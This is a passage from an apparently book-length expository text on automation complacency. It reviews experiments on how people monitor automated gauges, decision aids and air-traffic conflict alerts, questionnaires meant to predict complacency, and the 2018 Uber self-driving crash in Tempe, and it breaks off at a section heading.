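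Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) gave people a single failure to find in a 30-minute session. People doing several tasks were less likely to notice it when automation monitored the gauges than when they monitored the gauges themselves. They were also less likely to notice it near the end of the session than near the beginning. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) also tested whether people would notice a single failure, but over three sessions, and found that people who trusted the automation more tended to monitor it less well.

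In Thackray and Touchstone's radar experiment, all 20 aided students noticed the first pair that the computer missed, but they took twice as long as the unaided students. This is a mild form of the first-failure effect that Wickens emphasises. In the 1993 simulation, by contrast, the groups began at a similar level and separated later. Surprise at a first failure and a gradual decline in checking are probably separate problems, and a warning that the automation can fail might help with one more than the other.

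Bowden and colleagues tested the value of such a warning. Their automation also failed only once, and they used instructions to vary how reliable people expected it to be at that moment. People were more likely to notice the failure if it came when they expected low reliability. Trust still rose as the automation kept working, so experience mattered as well as instructions. This suggests that operators could benefit from knowing when automation is more likely to fail, such as when a receiver has lost its satellite signal. But the system has to detect the risk and communicate it clearly, which the Royal Majesty's receiver did not do.

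### Why a manual comparison matters

To tell whether automation caused a low detection rate, researchers need a comparison group that does all three tasks by hand. Someone busy steering and pumping fuel might miss the same gauge failures without any automation.

The original experiment had only a partial comparison with manual monitoring. Both groups detected malfunctions well during manual practice, but practice lasted ten minutes, came with different instructions and required people to find every malfunction. The alternating group is a better comparison for the effect of constant reliability, because it did the same work for the same time. However, this comparison cannot show whether people with alternating reliability would have done better still without automation. May and colleagues included manual monitoring and found that people noticed more malfunctions that way than with automation,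 even when the automation had low reliability.

A manual comparison is also necessary for deciding whether automation is worth having. Let $r$ be the share of malfunctions that the automation corrects, $d$ the share of the remaining ones that its supervisor notices, and $m$ the share that a person notices when working entirely by hand. The automation improves the overall detection of malfunctions if

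$$r + (1-r)d > m$$

Suppose that supervisors notice 33% of automation failures, as in the constant group, and that people working by hand notice 80% of malfunctions. The automation then has to be more than about 70% reliable for it and its supervisor to catch more malfunctions than a person working by hand. If people working by hand notice 90%, it has to be more than 85% reliable. At 56.25% reliability, the automation and its supervisor would together catch only 71% of malfunctions, fewer than a person working by hand in either case.

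In 2007 Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled 20 studies of diagnostic aids and estimated that people generally did worse with an aid than without one when its reliability was below about 70%. The match with the example is a coincidence, because the 80% is invented. Their figure is an average over many tasks, and the inequality shows why the threshold for any particular task could be quite different. The inequality also leaves out false alarms, which many real aids give but the 1993 automation never did, and any benefit from having more time for other work.

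## Air traffic controllers and a failed conflict warning: how much monitoring is enough

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers and tracked their eye movements. The original 1993 flight simulation had tested people who were not pilots, and counted what they missed without recording where they looked. When an automated aid failed to warn of a conflict, controllers were more likely to miss the conflict than when they worked by hand, and those who missed it had looked at the radar less. A controller with a good aid has reason to look at the radar less, so whether these controllers were complacent depends on how much looking would have been enough.

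### One conflict the aid did not report

The controllers worked in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots share decisions that controllers had made. Controllers would still have to step in when two aircraft were about to come too close. Parasuraman and Metzger (2005) note in *Integrated Automation Enhances Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection Performance Under Free Flight* that controllers in earlier simulations had trouble doing this in time without automation. Free Flight would therefore probably need an aid that predicts conflicts.

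In Metzger and Parasuraman's first experiment, the aid was reliable, and it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second, the aid failed to report one conflict, and controllers detected that conflict more often when they had no aid.

The controllers could find the conflict, but having the aid made them less likely to find it. Their experience did not prevent this effect, and other researchers had found the same when pilots did the 1993 simulation.

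The students in Thackray and Touchstone's study had only a radar screen to watch, and all of them noticed the first conflict that the computer missed. One likely reason for the difference is that controllers have other work. Parasuraman and Metzger expected that in heavy traffic, exchanging text messages with aircraft could draw a controller's eyes away from the radar.

The link between looking at the radar less and missing the conflict is weaker evidence of cause. Nobody assigned some controllers to look less, so something else, such as difficulty keeping up with the other tasks, may explain both. The aid also failed only once, so each controller supplied a single hit or miss.

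Parasuraman and Metzger also tried putting the aid's information on the radar screen, so that controllers would be looking at the traffic when they consulted the aid. They compared simple visual warnings with enhanced ones and with warnings that added sound. As their title indicates, the integrated aid improved conflict detection. That is useful when the aid works, but it doesn't mean that a controller will notice a conflict the aid has missed, even if both aircraft are in plain view.

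### What a gaze record leaves out

An eye tracker records where a person looks, for how long and in what order. Researchers can use the record to calculate what share of the time a pilot spent looking at each instrument, or how long the pilot went without looking at it. The second measure is especially relevant to complacency because it is the time between checks.

Attention doesn't always follow the eyes, though. Mumaw and Billman give several examples in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*. Pilots' minds wander to a holiday or a family problem while their eyes stay on the instruments, and a pilot facing a display may be working out what a controller has just said over the radio. People also notice some things from the corner of the eye, such as a quickly changing altitude reading, without the eye tracker recording a look.

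Even a pilot who is looking at an instrument may not grasp what it shows. Mumaw and Billman discuss a 2007 study in which Nadine Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens put 20 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and, during cruise, set the autopilot to a wrong mode that would not start the descent at the planned point. Four pilots made sure the right mode was on in time. Of the other 16, nine looked directly at the name of the wrong mode and did nothing.

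A researcher with only the gaze record would have concluded that those nine pilots had checked the mode. Some of them may have read it correctly without knowing what it would do, and many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised. In Endsley's terms, reading the mode without knowing what it will do is a failure of comprehension, and looking more often would not have corrected it.

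Gaze is better evidence that a controller missed something than that she noticed it. If she never looked at the part of the radar where the conflict was developing, she probably didn't know about it, but if she did look, she may still not have known. Mumaw and Billman recommend combining gaze with other evidence, such as what pilots do with the controls, what they say to each other and how they answer questions about the aircraft.

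### Moving the gauges into view

In 1997, Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Parasuraman tested whether people miss failures because the automated gauges are off to one side. They used the same kind of flight simulation as in 1993, but moved the engine gauges to the centre of the screen. People still monitored the automation poorly.

Jacqueline Duley and colleagues went further the same year and laid the gauges over the tracking task. People could now see the gauges while steering without looking away from the target, but complacency persisted here too.

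These results suggest that people can look at a failure without noticing it. In a well-known experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, people followed one part of the action in a video, and almost half failed to notice something unexpected in the same place, such as a person in a gorilla suit walking through. Someone keeping a target centred may miss a gauge behind it in much the same way.

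This is discouraging for designers, because moving a display would have been an easy fix. It also complicates the definition of complacency as checking too seldom, since a person whose eyes pass over the gauges every second is, by one measure, checking them constantly.

### Moray's objection

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers had not shown complacency. Most had inferred it from failures that people missed. A person with several displays to watch can look at only one at a time, so even someone who divides their attention as well as possible will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. To show complacency, a researcher has to show that the person checked less often than an ideal supervisor would have.

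In 2003, Moray distinguished complacent supervisors from sceptical ones, who check too often and neglect their other work. He called monitoring at the right rate "eutactic". Detection rate alone is not enough to distinguish these behaviours, because a eutactic supervisor may miss many failures, while a sceptical one may catch them all but neglect other tasks. He and Inagaki also thought that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be the fault of a badly designed system.

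In the 1993 simulation, a faulty gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so a person who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds and noticed every fault in view would have caught a third of the failures. That is about the rate for the group with constant reliability. A glance every 12 seconds would have caught about 83%, close to the rate for the other group. The gap between the groups could therefore come entirely from looking five times a minute instead of twice. Whether twice a minute was too seldom depends on how much the extra looks would have harmed steering and fuel management.

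### A simple inspection model

A small model can illustrate what an ideal rate might look like. Suppose that a supervisor checks a machine at regular intervals of $T$ hours. Each check costs $c$, the machine fails at random $\lambda$ times an hour on average, and every hour that a failure goes undetected costs $L$. A failure is equally likely at any point between two checks, so it lasts $T/2$ hours on average before the supervisor finds it. The average cost per hour is then

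$$C(T) = \frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda L T}{2}$$

The first term is the cost of checking, which falls as the checks get further apart. The second is the cost of undetected failures, which rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, at

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda L}}$$

Suppose that a check takes 5 seconds and that an hour of undetected failure is as costly as losing 10 hours of the supervisor's attention. The invented failure rates below then give these results:

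| Failure rate | Best interval between checks | Average time a failure goes undetected | Share of failures found within 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 hours | 3.2 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 100% |
| One in 100 hours | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 100% |
| One in 1,000 hours | 32 minutes | 16 minutes | 47% |

Checking reliable machines less often can therefore be rational. The ideal supervisor of the most reliable machine takes ten times as long to find a failure as the ideal supervisor of the least reliable one. If an experimenter counted every failure not found within 15 minutes as a miss, the supervisor of the most reliable machine would be scored as missing more than half of them, even though she checks as often as she should.

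Under the same formula, even a very reliable machine can need frequent checks if its failures are expensive. The Royal Majesty's GPS had worked well for more than three years, or about 26,000 hours. The grounding cost about $7 million after about 33.5 hours of undetected failure, or roughly $210,000 an hour. If comparing the two receivers took a minute of an officer's time, worth a dollar, the best interval between checks would have been about 30 minutes.

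These figures are crude. The failure rate is based on a single failure, and the loss came all at once when the ship hit the shoal, so a comparison every few hours might have been enough. But making no deliberate comparison in 34 hours was too little monitoring under any plausible figures, especially as the officers had little else to do, so Moray's objection doesn't excuse them.

The model also assumes that every check succeeds, which the experiments on display position give reason to doubt, and that the supervisor knows the failure rate. People can rarely know this rate for a machine they have never seen fail. For example, a machine that has run for three years without a failure could still have a true rate of one failure a year, which would call for checks about 1.7 times as often as a rate of one in three years.

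People also don't necessarily adjust their checking to match the model. *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) describes an experiment in which 96 people supervised automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. The least reliable display made six times as many errors as the most reliable one, so by the square-root rule people should have looked at it nearly two and a half times as often, if errors on each display were equally serious. Instead, they divided their attention about equally among the three.

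That result doesn't fit either side of the argument very well. People detected failures at nearly the same rate however reliable the display was, but if reliable automation makes people complacent, they should have missed more failures of the most reliable display. If people divide their attention rationally, they should have looked at that display less. They may not have learned which displays were more reliable. They detected fewer failures when their workload was high, and they overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, which draw attention to themselves.

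### An ideal rate for the 1993 simulation

Bagheri and Jamieson recorded eye movements when they repeated the 1993 experiment. People whose automation was always highly reliable looked at the gauges less than the other groups and caught fewer failures. To find out whether this group had looked too little, Bagheri and Jamieson worked out an ideal division of attention in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*.

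First they had people look at one task at a fixed pace, set by a metronome, and measured how much performance suffered at each pace. They fitted a curve to the results for each of the three tasks. Assuming that a person could look at one thing per second, they then calculated that the total loss would be smallest if the person looked at the tracking task every 1.5 seconds, the gauges every 4.3 seconds and the fuel display every 8.5 seconds.

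The ideal rate for checking the gauges was almost the same whether the automation corrected 87.5% of the malfunctions or 56.25%. This seems to contradict the inspection model, in which a more reliable machine needs fewer checks. The rates were so close because Bagheri and Jamieson measured the loss as the percentage of failures missed. The more reliable automation failed twice in each ten-minute block, so missing one failure counted as a 50% loss. The less reliable automation failed seven times, so missing one counted as a 14% loss. Each failure of the more reliable automation therefore counted 3.5 times as much. If every missed failure had counted equally, an ideal supervisor would have had less reason to watch the more reliable automation.

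Neither choice is wrong, because an experimenter who tells people that three tasks are equally important has not told them whether missing one failure out of two is worse than missing one out of seven. The ideal rate depends on the answer, so two researchers could use the same gaze record and disagree about whether a person was complacent.

By Bagheri and Jamieson's standard, people with constantly reliable automation looked at the gauges too little. Two of the other three groups also fell significantly short of the ideal division of attention, mostly because people looked at the tracking task too rarely and the fuel display too often. Bagheri and Jamieson did not expect anyone to reach the ideal, since people had to look away from the screen to use the keyboard.

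The group with constantly reliable automation then improved, and by the eighth ten-minute block its members were monitoring the gauges about as efficiently as everyone else. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor performance, because complacency is supposed to grow as people get used to reliable automation.

Yet this group still caught fewer failures even after its monitoring of the gauges improved. Each group had only six people, so the difference may be due to chance. Or they may have begun to look at the gauges as often as the others but taken in less, as people seem to do when the gauges are right in front of them. If so, the conclusion that they were not complacent holds only if complacency is defined by how often people look.

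Bagheri and Jamieson suggested a different reason for the original shortfall: people get little reward for looking at reliable automation. A person who looks at the gauges every 4.3 seconds looks about 140 times in ten minutes. That person finds a failure about once in 20 looks with the less reliable automation, but only about once in 70 with the more reliable automation. In 1963 Harry Jerison and J. F. Wing had argued that detecting something encourages people to keep looking. Finding few failures could therefore make people look less, even if they are not self-satisfied.

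They also noticed that a person who looked at the gauges at the ideal rate would catch almost every malfunction without automation, so they doubted that the simulation gave people a good reason to automate the gauges.

### Checking a diagnosis

A standard for monitoring is easier to set when the automation gives advice that a person can verify. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey set one in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). Their participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system normally ran by itself, but when something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended what to do. The participants could accept the diagnosis at once or check the system's readings first.

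*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) explains how a later version of the simulation records these checks. Each reading stays hidden until the person clicks on it, and then appears for ten seconds. Most faults have a distinctive pattern that a person can confirm with two to four particular readings. If confirming a leaking valve requires three readings, a person who opens two of them has done two-thirds of the necessary checking.

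Hiding each reading until the person clicks on it solves several problems with measuring gaze. Nobody can see a hidden reading from the corner of the eye, and the computer logs every click. The standard for checking also doesn't depend on whether the person made an error, so someone who accepts a correct diagnosis without looking at any readings still scores zero.

Bahner and colleagues also tested a form of training. Some of the 24 participants encountered wrong diagnoses from the aid while practising, and the rest only heard that it could be wrong. During the test, the aid gave everyone a wrong diagnosis.

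People generally checked less than they needed to. Those who had seen the aid fail in training checked more, so the experience reduced complacency, but it did not reliably stop people from following the wrong diagnosis. Five participants (about 21%) followed it, and an experiment with so few errors could easily have missed a real benefit. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

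In another experiment from the same year, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues report that in both experiments, people who made this error had generally not verified the aid's advice properly. Only a minority of those who had checked everything necessary went wrong. Most of the errors therefore seem to have come from too little checking rather than from weighing the evidence badly. This supports the view that automation bias and complacency overlap.

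The minority had all the evidence they needed. In two further experiments, Manzey and colleagues identified three ways people end up following wrong advice. They may not look at all the readings, they may see a reading that contradicts the aid and discount it, or they may open the right reading without taking it in. The third resembles what happened when Duley and colleagues put the gauges in front of people. Training that makes people open more readings would directly help only with the first.

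The first of the two experiments, with 56 engineering students, also compared aids that did different amounts of the work. One gave only a diagnosis, one added recommended actions, and one carried out the actions itself once the person agreed. The researchers expected people to check the most automated aid least, but people were similarly complacent with all three. In the second experiment, a failure of the aid had a stronger effect than a spell of good performance. A few bad experiences may therefore offset a long run of good ones, which is encouraging for training that includes failures.

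Bahner and colleagues' standard still doesn't fully answer Moray, because it specifies what a person must look at to be sure of a diagnosis but not whether being sure is worth the time. Checking is worthwhile when the chance that the aid is wrong, multiplied by the harm a wrong diagnosis would do, outweighs the time and effort of checking. If the aid is wrong once in 100 diagnoses and each check takes 30 seconds, checking every diagnosis is worthwhile only if a wrong one is worse than losing 50 minutes. In a real capsule it would be, because the crew might lose its oxygen. There is no such danger in a laboratory, so a student who skips a reading to get on with another task may be making a sensible choice.

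Full verification can also cancel much of the aid's benefit, because a person needs largely the same readings to confirm a diagnosis as to make it by hand. Programmers face the same difficulty when they check an AI agent's code. A designer could make the checks quicker, for instance by showing the two or three relevant readings beside each diagnosis. In the inspection model, cutting the time per check to a quarter halves the best interval between checks, so an ideal supervisor would check twice as often and still spend half as much time checking overall.

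## Questionnaires on the tendency to complacency

In the 1993 flight simulation, people with the same automation and the same instructions differed widely in how many failures they noticed. If a short questionnaire could identify the people most likely to stop checking, an airline could train them differently before they missed anything. Such questionnaires are meant to measure complacency potential, a general attitude or tendency that may lead a person to behave complacently. There are two main scales. The older one mostly measures how favourably people regard automation, and the newer one measures how willing they say they are to monitor it. There is little evidence that either scale predicts how people monitor automation in practice.

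### The 1993 rating scale

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), in *Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, introduced the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale. They expected attitudes to lead to complacency only in combination with other conditions. For example, a pilot who is overconfident in automation might monitor it badly when also faced with a heavy workload, fatigue or unfamiliar equipment.

The questionnaire began as 100 statements about the benefits and costs of automation, based on aviation incident reports, existing questionnaires about computers, and conversations with engineers and psychologists. Four readers who knew the incident reports chose 20 of the statements, of which 16 counted towards the score and four were fillers.

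The statements are about everyday machines. One reads "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller". Another is that automatic landing and similar systems have made air travel safer, and a third is that searching a library's card catalogue by hand is more reliable than searching by computer. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers reverse the scores for statements unfavourable to automation, so someone who strongly agrees about the card catalogue gets 1 point instead of 5. Totals run from 16 to 80, and a high total means high complacency potential.

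The first 139 people to complete the scale, all students, averaged 57.7, above the midpoint of 48, so the typical student thought fairly well of automation. When 44 of them completed it again three months later, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.87, so the scale seems to measure something stable.

Singh and colleagues then used factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike, and found five groups. They described one as a general attitude to automation and the other four as components of complacency: confidence, reliance, trust and safety.

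The statements do not fully support these labels. Someone who agrees that automatic landing has made flying safer gets a higher score for complacency potential, but may just be well informed. None of the published statements is about how often a person would check a machine. The closest one describes a driver who has set the cruise control below the speed limit and still worries, when passing a police radar, that it might not be working.

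### Scores and missed failures

The correlation usually cited for the scale comes from *Individual Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (Singh and colleagues, 1993), in which 24 non-pilots did the same three tasks as in the original experiment. Among those with high complacency potential, scores correlated at −0.42 with the detection rate, so people with higher scores tended to notice fewer automation failures.

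A correlation of −0.42 would account for about 18% of the variation in detection within this subgroup, but the subgroup had only 12 people if the researchers split the 24 at the median score. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anything from about −0.80 to +0.20, so the scale might have had no relationship with detection.

It is also unclear why the relationship should appear only among high scorers. Attitudes may matter only when they are very favourable. But testing the whole group, then the high scorers, then the low scorers gives three chances to find a relationship, so the result needed to be repeated with a larger group.

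Gawron describes a 2001 experiment by Lawrence Prinzel, Holly DeVries and two colleagues in which forty students did the same three kinds of task in two 40-minute sessions. Students who scored above the median on a complacency scale monitored the automation less well than those who scored below it.

They also did worse at manual tracking, so they had not simply moved their attention to the manual work. Doing worse at both tasks looks more like a general difficulty with paying attention, or a lack of interest in the experiment.

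Results from the study's other questionnaires are consistent with this. Complacency scores correlated at 0.60 with proneness to boredom and at 0.71 with everyday lapses, such as failing to notice signposts. These correlations are surprisingly high for a scale made up of opinions about cash machines and landing systems. Prinzel and colleagues concluded that personality affects who becomes complacent. DeVries (2001) reached the same conclusion in *An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures*, a master's thesis on the same three traits, but the thesis and the joint report may well be based on the same data.

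### Personality and self-confidence

Broad personality traits have predicted monitoring less well. In the experiment with 24 people, introversion and extraversion were unrelated to monitoring. People who felt more energetic noticed more failures at first when the automation's reliability was constant, but energy depends partly on how someone feels that day.

Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, instead studied people's confidence in their own ability to monitor. Thirty people, most of them trainee or private pilots, watched pairs of lines on a screen for half an hour and pressed a key whenever a pair was slightly taller than usual. They then rated their confidence in their ability to do this. The more confident half had performed about as well as the less confident half, so the ratings reflected belief more than skill.

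A week later, the participants did the flight simulation. Prinzel scored their monitoring on a scale from 0.5 to 1, where 1 means noticing every failure with no false alarms. The confident half averaged 0.89 and the less confident half 0.74. Only the less confident half showed the pattern that researchers call complacency, a clear drop in monitoring caused by the automation's constant reliability.

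But the less confident people did better when the workload was high. Everyone could hand the tracking task over to the automation at busy times, and 87% of the less confident people did so, while none of the confident ones did. Prinzel suggests that this freed their attention for monitoring. An employer who selected for self-confidence might therefore get people who monitor the automation well when the workload is low but refuse its help when it is high. With only 15 people in each half, the study is too small to justify selecting by personality, but it does give a reason to be wary of it.

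### A revised scale with two parts

By 2019 the original scale was out of date. One statement was about programming a video recorder, and researchers had come to define complacency by how people monitor automation. Stephanie Merritt and six colleagues therefore wrote ten new statements that named no particular technology. Many described being busy, because complacency occurs mainly when people have several things to do.

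They recruited 500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept the answers of 475. Using half the sample, they found that the ten statements fell into two groups of five, and they confirmed this with the other half:

- **Alleviating workload:** attitudes to using automation to save effort. One statement is "Automation should be used to ease people's workload."
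- **Monitoring:** attitudes to watching automation while it runs. One statement is "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time."

People again answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Two of the monitoring statements support monitoring, so researchers reverse the scores for those two. Someone who strongly agrees that they would watch automation carefully even when busy gets 1 point for that statement. So does someone who strongly disagrees that constant monitoring is a waste of time. A high score on the monitoring scale therefore means a person is unwilling to monitor, despite the scale's name.

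The two scales correlated at only 0.14, so Merritt and colleagues recommended treating them as separate measures. This makes sense because a person may be happy to let a machine do the work and still intend to monitor it.

Everyone also answered the 12 statements from the old scale that its creators had published. The four-part structure from 1993 fitted these answers poorly. So did the assumption that all the statements measure one thing, which many researchers had made when they added up a single total. The old scale had a correlation of 0.54 with the new workload scale but only 0.05 with the monitoring scale, so it seems to measure whether people like using automation.

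The scale's parts were also less consistent than they had first appeared. Cronbach's alpha is a common index of how well the statements in a scale agree with each other, and its maximum is 1. The alphas for the four complacency groups ranged from 0.82 to 0.95 in 1993 and from 0.34 to 0.71 in 2019. The largest fall, from 0.95 to 0.34, was in the safety group, which has only two statements, the ones about depositing money and the video recorder.

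Age and the four missing statements may explain some of the difference, but the 1993 figures also conflict with each other. Singh and colleagues reported an alpha of 0.90 for the whole scale. Their strongest factor, however, accounted for 19.1% of the variation in 16 statements, or as much as about 3.05 statements. If every statement has equal variance, alpha then cannot be higher than

$$\frac{16}{15}\left(1-\frac{1}{3.05}\right) \approx 0.72$$

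Merritt and colleagues obtained a reliability of 0.74 for their 12 statements, which is respectable for a research questionnaire but low for deciding which individual pilots need extra training.

### Imagined checking

Merritt and colleagues tested whether the scales predicted how often people said they would monitor automation. They asked people to imagine being very busy in five situations, including riding in a self-driving car and using the autopilot of a full passenger jet, and to rate how often they would monitor the automation in each, from 1 (never) to 5 (constantly).

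The monitoring scale had a correlation of −0.38 with these answers. The correlations for the old scale (−0.08) and the workload scale (−0.07) were not distinguishable from zero. Merritt and colleagues also report the main result as a regression coefficient of −0.42, which is unrelated to the −0.42 from the flight simulation.

The paper contradicts itself about the direction of this result, saying in one place that high scorers were less complacent and in another that they preferred to monitor less. The scoring supports the second description. A high score on the monitoring scale means that someone sees little point in monitoring, and a high score on the outcome measure means that they said they would check often. A negative correlation therefore means that people who saw less point in monitoring said they would check less often.

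On this reading, the result is sensible but not very impressive, because people had just said whether they would watch automation carefully when they were asked, in the same sitting, how often they would watch it. The two sets of questions overlap so much that a correlation of 0.38 might seem low. With that correlation, about 62% of people who scored above the median on the scale would fall in the lower half for stated checking, compared with 50% if scale scores were unrelated to stated checking.

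More importantly, the respondents did not monitor any automation. Presumably few had flown a jet, and someone who says they would watch an autopilot constantly may stop without noticing after 20 uneventful minutes. Merritt and colleagues acknowledged the problem and called for tests with eye tracking or real failures of an automated aid.

A literature search found no study from 2020 to 2026 that had tested either scale against gaze, checking or detected failures. Researchers have the means to run such a test. *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust* (2026) reports a driving-simulator study in which researchers recorded participants' eye movements and had them complete three scales. The scales covered personality, trust in other people and trust in automation, but not complacency potential.

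Even if questionnaire scores closely matched how people actually check the machine, that would not answer Moray's objection. An ideal supervisor of a very reliable machine might well agree that constant monitoring is a waste of time, and so score high for complacency.

### Why trust ratings are a weak substitute

Many researchers measure trust instead, assuming that people who trust a machine will not watch it. The evidence for this is mixed. Bailey and Scerbo found a link between trust and poor monitoring, but Bagheri and Jamieson's correlation of −0.39 came from only 24 people, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to zero.

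The results may differ because the automation failed only once in Bailey and Scerbo's study, but often enough in Bagheri and Jamieson's to regularly remind even trusting people to check it. If so, trust would matter most with very reliable automation, where people have little else to help them decide how closely to monitor it.

Merritt and colleagues also measured people's general tendency to trust machines. It correlated only weakly (−0.15) with how often they said they would check, accounting for about 2% of the variation. Trust in a particular machine may be a better predictor.

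*Understanding Is Key* (2018) combined workplace observation of railway signallers, who control train movements, with a questionnaire about the automation they used every day. Signallers who trusted the automation more and understood it better were more content to leave it unmonitored and intervened less. Understanding distinguished those who intervened often from those who rarely did, more than the system's perceived reliability or competence. Trust was therefore linked to less monitoring, but a signaller who knows what the system will do next may be justified in monitoring it less.

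Newer work on AI has improved the trust questionnaires but has not closed this gap. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested the 12-statement Trust in Automation Scale, from 2000, and produced a short version with three statements: that the person is confident in the system, that it is reliable and that they can trust it. People read short descriptions of AI systems and rated the systems. In one description, an assistant had helped the reader choose a phone plan. Those who read that the plan had suited them gave the assistant an average of 5.2 out of 7 on the short version, and those who read that the plan had poor reception gave it 2.7.

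The ratings therefore depend on how well a system performs, as they should, so a high score may reflect a good system rather than a careless person. Trust scores also strongly predicted whether people said they would follow the system's recommendations. This was again an imagined choice, and accepting advice is closer to automation bias than to monitoring. McGrath and colleagues did not measure whether anyone checked the phone plan before signing up.

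*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires on using generative AI, warns that a high or low trust score does not by itself show good judgment. Good judgment depends on whether a person's trust changes with evidence about the system and whether their actions suit the risk. A researcher could test this by making an aid less reliable halfway through an experiment and recording both how much participants say they trust it and how often they check its output. If the trust ratings fall but participants check no more often, a trust questionnaire alone would give the wrong impression of their behavior.

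Another approach is to ask people what they do instead of how they feel. *Beyond AI Literacy* describes a scale by Hou and colleagues that sorts people's use of AI in problem solving into reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative. Such reported behavior is closer to monitoring than trust is, and Hou and colleagues tested the scale on large samples, with 800 responses for the first analysis. But the answers are accurate only if people know how carefully they checked and are willing to admit it. The same problem arises when programmers rate how thoroughly they reviewed an AI agent's code.

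## The 2018 Tempe crash: a safety driver supervising an automated car

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, whom Uber called a vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel to supervise the car, but she was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. Because the car recorded what its sensors detected and where she looked, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes her lapse far more precisely than the agency could describe the lapses on the Royal Majesty.

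### The last six seconds

Uber had fitted its own driving system to a Volvo XC90. The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, travelling at about 45 mph, the speed limit. The system detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | |
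| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between unknown object and vehicle | |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object, partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her | |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, and withholds braking for one second | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
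| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system detected Herzberg early enough to stop but never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect this.

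Uber had programmed the one-second delay because a false alarm could otherwise make the car brake violently. The delay also gave the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when it began. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the crash within the braking limits Uber had set. In that situation, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which Uber turned off during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming the braking system's sensors worked perfectly. The system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

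### What Uber asked of the operator

The operator had to watch the road and the driving system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to report unusual events on a tablet, which a second person in the passenger seat had done until the autumn of 2017. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

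Uber banned operators from using phones and had a camera facing each one, but managers rarely reviewed the video unless someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

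The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. It also cited the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, for crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona for insufficient oversight of testing.

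### How long an attentive operator would have had

The car came out of a curve 243 feet from the crash site, 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking hard within the next 1.9 seconds. That estimate is probably cautious, because at 44 mph the car needed about 70 feet to stop, which left about 173 feet, or 2.7 seconds of travel, before the driver had to brake. The operator looked up only about one second before impact.

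But a supervisor has a harder decision than a driver. Uber expected operators to intervene only if a collision was imminent, not every time the system misclassified something. An attentive operator might have seen Herzberg at once and then waited for the car to slow, using up part of the 2.7 seconds. The tablet displayed the route and the car's movement, but the NTSB describes no display of how the system had classified nearby objects. The operator would have had to infer the error from the car's failure to slow.

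Supervisors may also react more slowly than drivers. According to Visual Expert, a human factors expert's website, a nearly universal finding is that supervisors react more slowly the longer the automation has been driving. The NTSB still seems right that an attentive operator would "likely" have had enough time, but the margin was small.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the operator showed that she could react to an alert. The system sounded one because it was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later. Its only alert about the collision came 0.2 seconds before impact.

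### What the recordings leave out

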